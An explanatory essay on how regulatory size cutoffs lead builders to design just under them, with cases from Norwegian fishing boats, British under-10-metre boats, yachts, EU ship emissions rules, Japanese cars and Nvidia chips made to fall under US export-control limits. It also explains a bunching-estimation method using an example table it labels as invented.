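Many owners nevertheless built right up to the limits. Nyrud and Dreyer looked for boats built after 2005 that were no more than 10 centimetres under a limit and less than three times as long as they were wide. They found 130 such boats, which Norwegians call *paragrafbåter*, or paragraph boats. The last column below shows how long each group's average boat would be at three times its actual width.

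| Length group | Paragraph boats | Average length | Average beam | Length at three to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 11 m | 87 | 10.98 m | 4.28 m | 12.84 m (+17%) |
| 11–15 m | 36 | 14.98 m | 6.43 m | 19.28 m (+29%) |
| 15–21 m | 7 | 20.96 m | 8.67 m | 26.01 m (+24%) |

Some boats are less than twice as long as they are wide. Their shape is better evidence of the limit's effect than their number, since a count cannot show how many owners would have chosen about 15 metres anyway. Owners also had a second reason not to exceed 15 metres, because maritime safety rules required higher certificates above that length, according to Erlandsen.

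The problems with these boats were well known by 2004, when Erlandsen reported on a previously confidential study in which three researchers at the Norwegian institute SINTEF recommended relaxing the length limits. One of them, Halvard Aasjord, said that in several classes every boat from the previous decade was a paragraph boat. Fifteen years earlier, a 70-foot boat had suited the nets used along the coast. Nearly the whole fleet then switched to Danish seines, large nets hauled in with long ropes, and Aasjord said that 70-foot boats now carried equipment meant for a 120-foot boat. Builders mounted heavy steel winches high up near the bow, and skippers complained of violent pitching. Many of the larger boats, around 90 feet long, already needed a lot of fixed ballast to stay stable, which left their decks close to the water.

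*Størrelsesbegrensning for store kystfartøy* (2007), the Norwegian government consultation paper that proposed dropping the upper limit, then 28 metres, shows the same pattern. Of 231 vessels between 21 and 28 metres, 74 were in the last metre below the limit. These were also the youngest, averaging 19 years old against 25 for the whole group, and the ministry inferred that owners moved up to the limit when they replaced a boat. Another 60 vessels measured between 21 and 22 metres. Until 2005, boats fishing for mackerel and North Sea herring had a separate limit of 21.35 metres, or 70 feet. Boats were still clustered around that length two years after the limit ended, because fishing boats last for decades.

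### What the shape costs in energy

In 2004, Erlandsen could find no scientific estimate of how much extra fuel paragraph boats burned, but fishers told him that an ordinary 90-footer used as much as a large ocean-going seiner. *Broad beam rulebeaters low on efficiency* (Quentin, 2026) describes a study that now provides a better estimate. SINTEF Ocean and the research institute Nofima did the study with the companies Marin Design and Moen Marin for the Norwegian Seafood Research Fund. The researchers took three existing boat types, one from each class below 10.99, 14.99 and 20.99 metres, and used computer simulations of water flow to compare their hulls with lengthened versions.

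At normal transit speeds of 8 to 10 knots, the longer hulls typically needed 30 to 40% less energy. At 10 to 12 knots the reduction reached 50%. This increase is consistent with how wave resistance affects short hulls, especially those of the smaller boats, which at 10 knots have already passed the speed where it climbs steeply.

These savings are large, but they come from three hulls and apply to steaming at a given speed, while boats also spend time hauling gear and drifting. Quentin does not report how many metres the researchers added, so the saving per metre cannot be calculated. A fleet of less extreme boats would save less, and the saving also shrinks if owners of longer boats fit larger engines or sail faster.

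The length limits also affect the choice of engine. Batteries and gas tanks take up more room than diesel equipment, so the owner of a short boat has to give up cargo space for them. Eduardo Grimaldo, a technical manager at the research fund, calls the limits a bottleneck for lower emissions. The Norwegian government had already noted in its 2007 paper that several owners were considering natural gas engines but could hardly find room for the tanks within 28 metres.

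### The case for keeping the limits

The main defence of the system, also given by Grimaldo, is that the length limits help keep a varied fleet in coastal communities, and Norway's network of ports depends on that fleet. Small boats land their fish near home, while a large boat can carry a bigger catch to a distant plant. According to *Transforming coastal fisheries in Norway* (2025), limits on hold volume could help owners adopt cleaner engines, but could also shift the fleet towards larger vessels, change where they operate and weaken local businesses that depend on the catch.

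Another worry is that longer boats might freeze their catch on board. Freezers need space, so the 28-metre limit had probably kept many coastal boats from installing them. If more fish were frozen at sea, processing plants on shore would get less of the fresh fish that the government was trying to promote.

In 2019 a conservative-led government admitted that owners had adapted heavily to the limits and that height, beam and engine power also affect how much a boat can catch, but it kept length because the measure was familiar and easy to follow. For a government that wants to keep small boats in business, this choice is reasonable only if boats within the length limit stay small, and the broadest 15-metre boats show how large a boat can be while meeting the limit. But even if length doesn't measure catching capacity exactly, a limit that makes large boats somewhat awkward to run may still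 slow the movement of quota to a few big owners.

### From length to hold volume

Norway first relaxed its 28-metre limit in 2004, when it began letting owners of fairly new boats lengthen them past the limit if a design fault made them more likely to sink than a modern boat should be. Officials granted three exemptions, and the longest boat reached 32.4 metres.

The exemption created a new problem because an owner could lengthen an unsafe new boat but could not order a safe boat of the same length. Extending the exemption to more boats would have made things worse, since owners might have built boats just under 28 metres, planning to lengthen them soon afterwards. The ministry therefore proposed replacing the limit altogether, citing safety, working conditions and fuel.

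In February 2008 a limit of 300 cubic metres of hold space replaced the 28-metre length limit. The other length groups kept their limits. In autumn 2010 the government raised the new limit to 500 cubic metres, mainly to make the rules easier for officials to check and for owners to follow. In 2017 it considered raising the limit to 600 or 700 cubic metres but kept it at 500. The Directorate of Fisheries had urged caution because coastal boats are meant to work in the fjords, where competition among them is strong.

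The ministry had not expected boats to get much longer, because it expected quotas to limit the size worth building and the three exempted boats had grown only modestly. But Nyrud and Dreyer counted 3 coastal boats over 28 metres in 2007, 17 by the end of 2008 and 67 in 2020, when the longest was 60.5 metres, more than twice the old limit. In 2020, boats over 28 metres landed about 100,000 tonnes of cod, haddock and saithe, 35% of the coastal fleet's catch of those fish. Including other catches, such as herring and mackerel, they landed about 225,000 tonnes, worth more than 2.3 billion kroner.

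Owners moved quickly because many had boats that were easy to lengthen. Of the 28 boats that grew past 28 metres between 2005 and 2020, 19 had measured between 27.3 and 27.5 metres, almost exactly 90 feet. Shipyards cut these hulls in two and added a new middle section, and most of the boats were back at sea within six months. The 19 boats gained an average of 8.8 metres in length and nothing in beam. Only one of the 28 lengthened boats got a new engine. The 19 boats' largest landings of cod, haddock and saithe rose from an average of 140 tonnes to 216, an increase of 55%.

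Others bought second-hand boats from the deep-sea fleet or from abroad to use while they waited for a shipyard. Most of these boats had left the coastal fleet by 2020. Of the 67 boats over 28 metres that year, 30 were new and 23 had been lengthened.

The first lengthened boats kept their old engines, which suggests that owners wanted space and a better hull more than power. New boats, however, have become longer and more powerful. Those built from 2018 to 2020 averaged 41.7 metres and 1,760 horsepower, compared with 35.9 metres and 1,352 horsepower for those built from 2008 to 2011. If boats keep growing, a more efficient hull shape may not lower fuel use.

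### How much of the growth came from the new measure

Governments often change several fishing rules at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of each. Nyrud and Dreyer address this by comparing groups of boats. All the boats in the Finnmark model fish the same stocks, can buy the same technology and sell in the same markets, and the division of quotas among the groups stayed fixed. Only the top group got a new measure of size. If that group then developed differently, the new measure is a likely cause.

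Nyrud and Dreyer use several measures of capacity. One is the Vessel Capacity Unit, or VCU, which combines the size and power of a boat:

VCU = length × beam + 0.45 × engine power

Length and beam are in metres and power is in kilowatts. The formula leaves out depth, and a bigger hold adds little to a boat's VCU. The 19 boats that grew from just under the limit gained only 13% in VCU, though they landed much larger catches.

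Nyrud and Dreyer conclude that the change of measure substantially raised the catching capacity of individual boats. Their figures also show strong growth in the groups that kept their length limits. The table shows how much each group's averages rose from 2006, before the change, to 2020.

| Group in which the quota originated | Average length | Average VCU |
|---|---|---|
| 11–15 m | +14% | +56% |
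| 15–21 m | +29% | +75% |
| 21 m and over (new measure) | +38% | +64% |

As expected, length grew most in the top group, which no longer had a length limit, but the group's growth in VCU did not stand out. The comparison is also flawed because some quota from the lower groups had moved to very long boats. This raises the averages of the lower groups, which are meant to show what happens without the change. Of the 67 boats over 28 metres in 2020, 27 fished on quota that came from groups below 21 metres.

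The history of individual boats is more persuasive. Before 2008, owners needed an exemption to exceed 28 metres, and only three got one. Within months of the change, owners were cutting open fairly new boats, built to the old limit, to lengthen them. The limit had clearly kept those boats shorter than their owners wanted. It is much less certain how much of their later growth in catch came from the new measure.

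Nyrud and Dreyer name three other influences that they did not separate out:

- **Quota purchases.** At about the same time, owners in this group gained more scope to buy and combine quotas. A boat with several quotas needs a larger hold, whatever the rule on length.
- **Rights to other fish.** Many owners could also fish for herring and mackerel with large encircling nets, for which a short boat is a serious handicap. They had more to gain from lengthening than owners who fished only for cod.
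- **Fishing areas.** Large boats may have to work farther from the coast. This could have discouraged some owners from lengthening.

Quota purchases also help explain why the ministry's forecast failed. The ministry had assumed that a boat's quota would limit its size, but an owner who wanted a bigger boat could buy more quota to fill it. From 2008 to 2020 the number of boats in the top group fell from 102 to 58, and the group's total VCU fell by 18%, although the average boat became much larger. *Fishing in deep waters* (Standal, Sønvisen and Asche, 2016) concluded that the Norwegian system had failed to prevent rapid growth of deep-sea vessels and a shift of quotas within the coastal group. For people who value the old fleet structure, that shift matters more than total capacity.

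The new measure also has gaps. The Directorate of Fisheries has had to specify which spaces count as hold and how to measure them, and Nyrud and Dreyer expect a new kind of paragraph boat designed around those definitions. They also expect a building boom if the government extends hold limits to the smaller groups. Owners would first lengthen today's broad boats, and boats no longer needed in one group would become temporary replacements in the group below.

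Owners who escaped the length limits may still be restricted by their boats' length. In December 2022 the directorate proposed using length to decide how close to the coast a boat may fish, with a drastic change for boats over 21 metres. Owners who had lengthened their boats to make them safer or more profitable could then lose some of their best fishing grounds.

### Britain's 10-metre line

In Britain the important cutoff was 10 metres. The journalist Phil Lockley, who covered the industry for Fishing News, recalls that boats under 10 metres had no fixed record of catches, while many owners of longer inshore boats faced pressure to join producer organisations, which manage quotas for their members. Britain also had to shrink its fleet to meet European targets, so it paid owners of the longer boats to scrap them. Many spent the money on a new boat under 10 metres that could catch more than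 the old one.

People in the trade called these boats "rule-beaters". The first ones exploited an ambiguity in what the rule meant by length. Builders took it to mean registered length, which runs from the front of the bow to the rudder stock, the shaft on which the rudder turns. Anything behind the rudder stock didn't count. One company, Cygnus Marine, already had a mould for a 38-foot export boat that suited this reading.

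The authorities feared that such boats would be less stable and changed the rule to overall length. This closed the measurement loophole, but owners still had an incentive to stay under 10 metres. Designers made boats wider, deeper and more powerful within the permitted length. They added nozzles around propellers to increase towing force, and auxiliary engines to run the winches so that the main engine could pull harder. Some boats that fished with pots or fixed nets had twice the deck space of their predecessors. Owners of existing boats just over the limit had the bow cut off or the stern moved forward, which shortened the boats but did little to reduce their ability to catch fish.

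Lockley wrote from memory and gave no fleet figures, and he may overstate how widespread the boom was. The Scottish Government's *Consultation on the Recommendations from the Scottish Licensing Review Working Group* supports his main point. Officials noticed in 2000 that owners were moving towards the top of the permitted range, and worried about the catches of "super under 10m boats". The consultation describes a sharp increase in the construction of highly efficient boats between 9 and 10 metres.

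Regulators responded by restricting how owners could combine licences from several boats to license a larger one. Such limits had existed since 1996 and were first set in VCUs. From January 2001, owners could no longer combine licences from boats under 8 metres to license a boat of 8 to 10 metres. Since November 2005 the limits have been on engine power, at 150 kilowatts for boats of 8 to 10 metres and 100 kilowatts for shorter ones.

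The power caps applied only when an owner combined licences, so a powerful boat that took over a single licence was not subject to them. The switch from VCUs to kilowatts also meant that the caps no longer took beam into account. The working group had asked for an exemption from the caps for fast boats that fish with pots, partly because it thought more power could make them safer.

Because the number of boats between 9 and 10 metres was growing, governments also set monthly catch limits for langoustines, first in the North Sea and later in waters to the west. A catch limit applies whatever the shape of the boat, but officials then need reliable records of what each boat lands.

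The 10-metre line still puts very different boats in one category. *Redefining 'small-scale' fishing to support English fisheries* (2018), a study led by Peter Davies at the University of York, reported that boats under 10 metres made up 76% of England's fishing boats but had access to less than 5% of its quota. Many therefore caught crabs, lobsters and other species without quotas. Some could carry a lot of gear and land large catches, but most used pots and fixed nets that do little damage to the seabed. Extra help for all boats under 10 metres would reach some powerful boats designed to fit just under the limit, and a stricter rule for all of them would restrict many boats that really are small.

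### Canada's limit on length and volume

Canada tried to close the gap by adding a second measure. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Vessel replacement rules for vessels less than 19.8M (65') LOA* limit both the overall length and the cubic number of many groundfish boats. The cubic number is length multiplied by beam and depth. For boats from 10.7 to 19.8 metres, a replacement may not exceed the upper length of its size class or the cubic number of the old boat. Each class also has a maximum cubic number, which in the Maritimes is 170 cubic metres for boats up to 13.7 metres and 600 for the class above.

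Suppose an owner has a boat 11 metres long, 5 metres wide and 2.5 metres deep, with a cubic number of 137.5. A wider replacement of the same length would have to be shallower. The owner could instead build a boat 13.6 metres long, 4.5 metres wide and about 2.2 metres deep, which would have better proportions and no more volume. A plain 11-metre limit would forbid the longer boat.

The benefit disappears once a boat reaches the top of its length class, because the owner can then change only its beam and depth. A second limit can stop the owner from regaining volume through beam, but the boat may still be poorly shaped. Norway's 2007 consultation paper notes that past limits combining length and tonnage had made boats harder to design, and that adapting to the rules had sometimes made them worse at sea.

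The Canadian rules contain no figures on how owners responded, so it is unclear whether the joint limit worked. Cubic number also leaves out engine power and gear, the features that British owners improved. Some Canadian fisheries still limited only length. A lobster licence in Areas 33 and 34, for instance, required a boat under 13.7 metres but set no cubic number, so owners there still had a reason to build wide boats.

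## How bunching below a ship cutoff is measured

A count of boats just under a length limit includes some that would have been that length without the limit. To work out how many owners chose a smaller ship because of a cutoff, an analyst needs to know what sizes people would have built if costs did not jump there. Nobody can observe those sizes, so the analyst estimates them from ships too far from the cutoff for the jump to matter. Economists developed this method to study how people adjust their incomes around steps in the tax schedule.

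### The estimate, step by step

1. Sort the ships into narrow bins of equal width and count the ships in each bin.
2. Set aside the bins around the cutoff, where the rule may have changed the counts.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the other bins and extend it across the ones set aside. The curve gives an expected count for every bin.
4. Below the cutoff, subtract the expected counts from the actual ones to get the excess. Above it, subtract the actual counts from the expected ones to get the gap.

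If *c*ⱼ is the actual count in bin *j* and *ĉ*ⱼ is the expected count, the excess *B* and the gap *M* are:

*B* = Σ (*c*ⱼ − *ĉ*ⱼ), over the bins set aside below the cutoff

*M* = Σ (*ĉ*ⱼ − *c*ⱼ), over the bins set aside above the cutoff

This example uses invented counts and a cutoff of 500 GT. The analyst excludes the bins from 480 to 559 GT. The straight line that best fits the other six bins falls by two ships per bin.

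| Size (GT) | Actual ships | Expected ships | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400–419 | 51 | 50 | +1 |
| 420–439 | 47 | 48 | −1 |
| 440–459 | 45 | 46 | −1 |
| 460–479 | 45 | 44 | +1 |
| **480–499** | 96 | 42 | **+54** |
| **500–519** | 6 | 40 | **−34** |
| **520–539** | 20 | 38 | **−18** |
| **540–559** | 34 | 36 | **−2** |
| 560–579 | 34 | 34 | 0 |
| 580–599 | 32 | 32 | 0 |

There are 54 more ships than expected below the cutoff, and the last bin below it holds 2.3 times the expected number. There are also 54 fewer ships than expected above it. If the missing ships all moved down to 499 GT, their tonnage fell by an average of about 19 GT.

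The excess of ships just below the cutoff should match the gap above it if owners responded only by choosing slightly smaller ships. A larger gap could mean that some owners decided not to build. If the excess is larger, owners may have chosen 499 GT over much bigger ships, or they may have chosen it for reasons unrelated to the cutoff.

The estimated excess depends on the curve. If the curve put 50 ships in the last bin below the line instead of 42, the excess would fall from 54 to 46. The method also needs enough ships for the counts to be fairly steady from bin to bin, which will be a problem for AI models sorted by training compute. The curve describes a world in which safety rules still exist but their cost does not jump at 500 GT.

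### Which owners come down to the line

The example in the first section gave every ton the same value, but an owner probably loses little by giving up the first few tons below the ideal size and more with each further ton. A simple model sets the yearly loss from building a ship of size *x* instead of the ideal size *s* at *k*(*s* − *x*)²/2, where *k* determines how quickly the loss grows.

Let *T* be the largest exempt size and *C* the yearly cost of crossing the cutoff. An owner whose ideal size is *T* or less builds that size and pays nothing extra. An owner with a larger ideal size has two sensible choices:

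- build the ideal ship and pay *C*
- build a ship of size *T* and lose *k*(*s* − *T*)²/2

Any size between *T* and *s* would mean paying *C* and having the wrong ship as well, and any size below *T* would give up space for no saving. The owner therefore comes down to *T* when

*k*(*s* − *T*)²/2 < *C*, which is the same as *s* < *T* + √(2*C*/*k*).

Suppose that *C* is $200,000 a year and *k* is $1,000. The square root is 20, so owners who want up to 20 GT more than the exempt size choose the exempt size instead. For an owner who wants 10 GT more, shrinking costs $50,000 and saves $200,000. An owner who wants 30 GT more would lose $450,000 by shrinking, so they pay the $200,000. Because of the square root, the cost of crossing must quadruple for the range to double.

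An analyst can also use the excess of ships below the line to estimate *C*, the cost of crossing it. If there would normally be *h* ships for each GT of size near the line, the excess is about *h* × √(2*C*/*k*), where the square root is the width of the range in GT. The invented fleet has about two ships per GT and an excess of 54, so the range is about 27 GT wide. If *k* is $1,000, *C* is about $365,000 a year.

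If all owners had the same costs, there would be no ships in the first 27 GT above the line, and counts would return to normal beyond that. The invented fleet instead has a partly filled gap 60 GT wide, as expected when owners differ in *C* and *k*. The calculation gives the cost that owners expect, which may be higher than the real cost, as it seems to be for yachts.

### Yachts on order

The yacht order book has the best published count of vessels under 500 GT. Its 2026 edition lists 932 yachts below that line, and 156 of them, or one in six, are aimed at 499 GT. According to Mower, the 2025 edition had 987 yachts under 500 GT, which was 86.7% of the total and leaves about 151 at or above the line. The number of yachts aimed at 499 GT in the 2026 edition is therefore close to the number at or above 500 GT the year before.

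The order book gives no counts for neighbouring sizes, so nobody can fit a curve to these figures. As a crude comparison, if the 932 yachts were spread evenly between 100 and 499 GT, about 47 would fall in the top 20 GT. There are probably more small yachts than large ones, so 47 is likely too high, and the excess would then be at least 100 yachts. However, these are designs on order, and some may measure a little more or less when finished.

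Thom Conboy, the yacht seller, thinks a 52-metre yacht of 600 GT would suit the largest share of buyers. If he is right, many owners who stop at 499 GT are giving up about 100 GT to avoid the modest running costs that Gregory Marshall describes.

### The EU's 5,000 GT line

Since 2018 the EU has required most cargo and passenger ships above 5,000 GT that use its ports to monitor and report their carbon dioxide emissions. Since January 2024 their owners have also had to pay for emissions through the EU's carbon market. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2015/757 on the monitoring, reporting and verification* (2025) counted 8,525 ships of 400 to 4,999 GT that called at EU ports in 2023, compared with 12,344 ships of 5,000 GT or more that reported under the rule.

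These totals cannot show bunching because they cover very wide ranges, and because the smaller group includes 1,065 fishing vessels and 896 yachts, which the reporting rule wholly or partly leaves out at any size.

The Commission also looked at how many of the smaller ships were between 4,000 and 4,999 GT. If ships were spread evenly from 400 to 4,999 GT, about 22% would fall in that band. The share was 32% among tankers, passenger ships and ferries that carry vehicles, and 19% among all types except general cargo and offshore ships. The 32% could reflect bunching, but a band 1,000 GT wide is too coarse to tell, and the Commission did not compare it with the number of ships between 5,000 and 5,999 GT.

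The campaign group Transport & Environment compared ships closer to the line. Armstrong (2022), in *Climate Impacts of Exemptions to EUʼs Shipping Proposals*, used data for 2019:

| Average per ship | 4,500–5,000 GT | 5,000–5,500 GT |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in 2019 | 3,983 tonnes | 3,628 tonnes |
| Engine power | 4,447 kW | 4,259 kW |

The exempt ships emitted 355 tonnes more on average than the covered ships. This is a good argument against using 5,000 GT as a proxy for emissions, but it is not evidence of bunching, which concerns the number of ships on each side of the cutoff. The averages cover all types of ship, and offshore vessels burn a lot of fuel for their size, so a few more of them below the cutoff could produce the difference.

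There appears to be no published estimate of the excess of ships just below any size cutoff. The closest is a test in a Swedish master's thesis, *Can targeted disclosure regulations facilitate the environmental transition of the shipping sector?* (Lundkvist, 2023). To find out whether the reporting rule had lowered emissions, Lundkvist compared ships just below 5,000 GT with ships just above. The comparison is fair only if owners have not chosen ship sizes to fall on a particular side of the cutoff, so Lundkvist tested for a jump in the number of ships at 5,000 GT.

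The sample had 235 ships between 4,500 and 5,000 GT and 280 between 5,000 and 5,500. The test found no significant jump, with a p-value of 0.16. This means that if there were no jump, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 16% of the time. Lundkvist misreads it as an almost 16% probability that owners had manipulated their ships' size.

The direction of the difference is more informative, because bunching would put more ships just below the cutoff than just above it, and within 26 GT there were 22 below and 35 above. However, the test could have missed a small amount of bunching. Its main comparison used 198 ships, and a simple coin-toss test would detect bunching only if at least 114 of them were below the cutoff, 15 more than half.

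It is also too early a test. The ships in it were sailing between 2017 and 2019, and owners had ordered most of them before they knew of the rule. Crossing the line was also cheap then. The European Commission estimates that monitoring and reporting cost about €3,390 a year for each large ship, which gave owners little reason to redesign one.

The carbon market has changed this. Transport & Environment's *Towards 2040* (2025) forecasts that including the smaller ships, which emit 17.8 million tonnes a year, would raise €1.5 billion in 2026. That is about €84 a tonne. At this price, a ship that emits 3,628 tonnes a year pays about €305,000, some 90 times the cost of reporting. By the condition above, the range of owners who shrink their ships should be more than nine times as wide as before. A good test would compare ships ordered before 2023, when the EU settled the change, with ships ordered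 since.

The EU has also begun to move the cutoff. In January 2025 it extended monitoring to general cargo and offshore ships of 400 GT or more, which brings in about 3,200 of the 8,525 smaller ships. These ships still do not have to buy carbon allowances, so most of the incentive to stay under 5,000 GT remains. By the end of 2026 the Commission must report on whether to extend the carbon market to ships between 400 and 4,999 GT. A 4,990 GT ship ordered today may sail for 25 years, but its owner could lose the saving within a few, which should discourage some bunching.

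### Cargo and fishing fleets

Most published fleet statistics are too coarse for measuring bunching. EMSA, the EU's maritime safety agency, reports all ships from 500 to 24,999 GT as one class.

Japan's figures for its coastal fleet are more finely divided. The table below uses the later of two years in *内航船の船型別船腹量*, a breakdown by size from the country's transport ministry (MLIT). The total matches the March 2018 total in a companion MLIT table, *内航船の船種別船腹量*. The tonnages are domestic, and for small ships these are lower than international tonnages.

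| Size class (GT) | Ships | Ships per 100 GT | Average size (GT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–199 | 733 | 733 | 172 |
| 200–299 | 334 | 334 | 260 |
| 300–399 | 198 | 198 | 351 |
| 400–499 | 1,046 | 1,046 | 490 |
| 500–699 | 162 | 81 | 634 |
| 700–999 | 435 | 145 | 810 |

There are about 13 times as many ships per 100 GT just below 500 GT as just above it. The average size is equally strong evidence of bunching. Ships spread evenly through the 400–499 GT class would average about 450 GT, but the actual average is 490, so at least two-thirds of them must measure more than 470 GT. In the 300–399 GT class, the average is right in the middle.

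The excess is hard to estimate. If the expected count is the midpoint between the neighbouring classes, it is about 140 ships, which makes the excess about 900. But at 140 ships per 100 GT, the 500–699 GT class would hold 280, and it holds only about 120 fewer than that. Ships that would otherwise have been just above the cutoff can therefore explain only a small part of the excess. Many owners may have reduced their ships by much more than 200 GT, or 499 GT may have become a standard size that yards offer and customers expect.

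Owners who exceed the cutoff seem to go well above it. Between 2008 and 2018, the number of ships of 500 to 699 GT fell from 288 to 162, while the number of 700 to 999 GT rose from 318 to 435. Example ships in the Japan Federation of Coastal Shipping Associations' *内航海運の活動* (2025) measure 748 and 749 GT as well as 499, which suggests another cluster just below 750. With clusters this close together, an analyst has hardly any undisturbed range to fit a curve to.

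For fishing boats, the Norwegian government's 2007 count allows a similar rough estimate. There were 97 boats between 22 and 27 metres, or about 19 per metre, in a range that leaves out the clusters at the 28-metre limit and the older 70-foot limit. The last metre below the 28-metre limit held 74 boats, almost four times as many as expected, an excess of about 55. Because 28 metres was close to an absolute limit, almost no boats were longer, so this excess can't be checked against a gap above the limit.

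### A full estimate for Japanese cars

*The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee 2014) applies the method to cars, for which the data are better. It examines Japanese fuel economy standards, which set easier targets for heavier cars. The targets fall in steps, so a carmaker can get an easier one by adding just enough weight to reach the next class. This incentive is the reverse of the one for ships, so the excess of cars appears at the start of the heavier class.

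Ito and Sallee's data covered every new model sold from 2001 to 2013, with about 1,200 to 1,700 versions a year. They sorted the versions into 10 kg bins and fitted a curve that ignored the bins at the steps. The extra cars at the steps had left other bins, which pulled the curve down, so measuring the excess against this curve would overstate it. To correct for this, they assumed that the extra cars came from the weight class just below, raised the curve there until the expected and actual totals matched, and repeated the calculation until the estimate stopped changing.

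At 1,520 kg the fuel-economy target dropped from 13 to 10.5 kilometres per litre. The curve predicted about 104 versions in that bin for 2001 to 2008, but there were about 389. The versions that moved gained an average of 115 kg. At 2,020 kg there were 8.5 times as many versions as predicted.

The strongest evidence is that when Japan introduced new standards in 2009 with steps at different weights, the bunching moved to the new steps. A preference for certain weights, or a standard set of parts, would not have caused that shift.

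Ito and Sallee estimate that carmakers made about 10% of cars heavier, by an average of 110 kg. The true weight gain is probably larger, since their method does not allow a car to move up by more than one class. Heavier cars use more fuel and are more likely to kill people outside them. They estimate the harm from that extra risk at $2,026 per affected car, or about $1 billion a year, using an existing estimate of the risk and a value of $9.3 million per life. The annual figure is rough because they applied a share of model versions to the five million cars sold each year, and some versions sell far better than others.

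### Did the ships shrink?

Ito and Sallee could treat a car's recorded weight as its true weight, but a cluster of ships at 499 GT may include both small ships and roomy ships whose measured tonnage understates their size.

To tell whether ships at 499 GT are really smaller or just have more uncounted space, an analyst can plot something the rule does not measure, such as length, cargo weight or engine power, against tonnage. If the ships are really smaller, these measurements should rise smoothly up to the cutoff. If designers have found uncounted space, ships just below the cutoff will be unusually large or powerful for their tonnage. The British fishing boats that lost part of their bow to get under 10 metres would stand out in a similar plot against length, because they have the engine and hold of a longer boat.

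One of the Japanese federation's example ships, a general cargo ship of 499 GT, is 70 metres long, 12.5 wide and 6.97 deep, so it would fit in a box of about 6,100 cubic metres. Another, an oil tanker with twice the tonnage, 998 GT, would fit in a box of about 5,000. This difference is a reason to look at the plans, but it isn't proof of measurement gaming, because the tanker still carries more weight and the two depths may run to different decks.

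Another check is to remeasure old ships by current practice. Conboy says that 50-metre yachts from the 1990s and 2000s that measured under 500 GT would measure 700 or 750 GT if built today. He does not separate the effect of stricter measurement from that of the larger crew cabins and engine rooms that newer rules require. Surveyors could isolate the effect of measurement by applying today's method to the old hulls.

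The method also misses any shrinking caused by charges that have no cutoff, such as port charges per GT and tonnage taxes. A tonnage tax lets a shipping company pay tax based on the size of its fleet instead of its profits, and the seafarers' study filed with the IMO calls it another serious incentive to reduce GT. Such charges shift the whole fleet towards smaller sizes, including the ships the analyst uses to fit the curve, and leave no pile-up.

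### Did safety suffer?

Counting ships on either side of a cutoff doesn't measure accidents. Comparing loss rates just below and just above the cutoff, even after allowing for age, type and trade, doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, because owners who go to some trouble to stay under the cutoff may also maintain and crew their ships differently. A higher loss rate at 499 GT could come from the owners, the design or the lighter rules.

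When a cutoff moves or a new one begins, researchers do better to track losses across the whole affected range, say 400 to 600 GT, because the total does not depend on which side of the cutoff owners chose. There may still be too few losses to detect a change. If one ship in a thousand sank each year, a group of a thousand ships would lose about ten in a decade, and chance alone could easily make it six or fourteen. Injuries, detentions by port inspectors and insurance claims are more frequent, so researchers could get an answer sooner by counting those.

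### Would the pile-up exist anyway?

Because people like round numbers, a buyer might ask for a 10-metre boat or a 500-ton ship without thinking of any rule. Ships ordered this way should fall on both sides of the figure, whereas ships built to avoid a rule fall only below it. An analyst can also check for bunching at round numbers where no duties begin. If there are as many ships at 449 GT as at 499 GT, the 500 GT rules are not the cause of the bunching at 499.

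Shipyards build ships in series, which also complicates the measurement. Twenty sister ships of 499 GT reflect a single design decision, so counting designs measures bunching better than counting ships.

Older rules are harder to exclude as a cause of bunching. On gCaptain, a forum for mariners, Cristián asked why so many tugs measure 299 GT. A reply pointed to an American rule that exempted towing vessels of less than 300 register tons from regular inspection. Most tugs now face inspection under newer rules, but those built to the old figure are still working. A forum reply is weak evidence, and there is at least one other possible cause, since the US Coast Guard noted in 1998 that the laws on seagoing motor vessels also begin at 300 tons.

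Sorting ships by the year they were ordered helps show whether a rule caused the bunching. If it did, the bunching should be absent among ships ordered before anyone expected the rule, and should fade among new ships once the rule has ended. Comparing types of ship can then show which of several rules with the same cutoff is responsible. For instance, the EU's carbon price has a 5,000 GT cutoff and applies to cargo ships only if they use European ports. Bunching caused by that price should be strongest among ships built for European trades and weak among similar ships that never use those ports.

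## AI chips designed to fall under export-control limits

Since October 2022 the United States has used numerical cutoffs to decide which AI chips need a licence for sale to China. Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, has responded with chips that fall just under the cutoffs. These chips are the closest AI counterpart to paragraph ships, because they are physical products with published specifications, and Nvidia altered them after the government announced a cutoff.

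There are too few chip models to fit a curve and estimate how many more models than expected fall below the cutoff. But most of the altered chips have a nearly identical model above it, so comparing the two shows what the maker gave up.

The US government refuses most licences for chips above the cutoff, so a maker loses nearly all Chinese sales of any chip that exceeds it. In this respect the chip rules resemble Norway's old 28-metre limit on fishing boats more than the tonnage cutoffs for cargo ships.

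### The 2022 rule and the A800

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China only if it met both of these conditions:

- a processing score of at least 4,800
- a data rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) to and from other chips, not counting most memory

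The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number being processed. Chips process shorter numbers faster, so multiplying by bit length makes speeds at different lengths comparable. The rule uses the highest speed the maker claims in a manual or brochure.

Nvidia's data sheet for the A100, its main AI chip in 2022, lists 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. At 8 bits the speed doubles to 624 trillion, so the score is the same. The data sheet also lists speeds twice as high for "sparse" calculations, which skip zeros, but those don't count under the rule. The A100's score was 4% over the first cutoff, and its data rate of 600 GB/s was exactly at the second.

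The rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, so a maker could avoid it by lowering either figure. (Canada's fishing rules, by contrast, require a replacement boat to stay within both its length limit and its volume limit.) In November 2022 Nvidia introduced the A800, which had the A100's processing score but a lower data rate of 400 GB/s. In 2023 it did the same with its next chip, the H100, whose Chinese version, the H800, exchanged data at 400 GB/s instead of 900.

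The data rate matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results. If H100s spent 80% of a training run calculating and 20% waiting for data, the waiting would take 2.25 times as long at 400 GB/s, and the run would take 25% longer. The developer could make up for this with more chips or better software.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used software to partly make up for the H800's slower links. It reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers assigned 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, about 15%, to moving data and scheduled the transfers so that the other units could keep calculating. Chips with faster links would also have needed some units for this work, so not all of that 15% was due to the slower links.

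The A800 was measured correctly. Like the broad Norwegian boats, it gave up some of what the rule measured, in this case data rate, but kept most of the ability the rule was meant to restrict.

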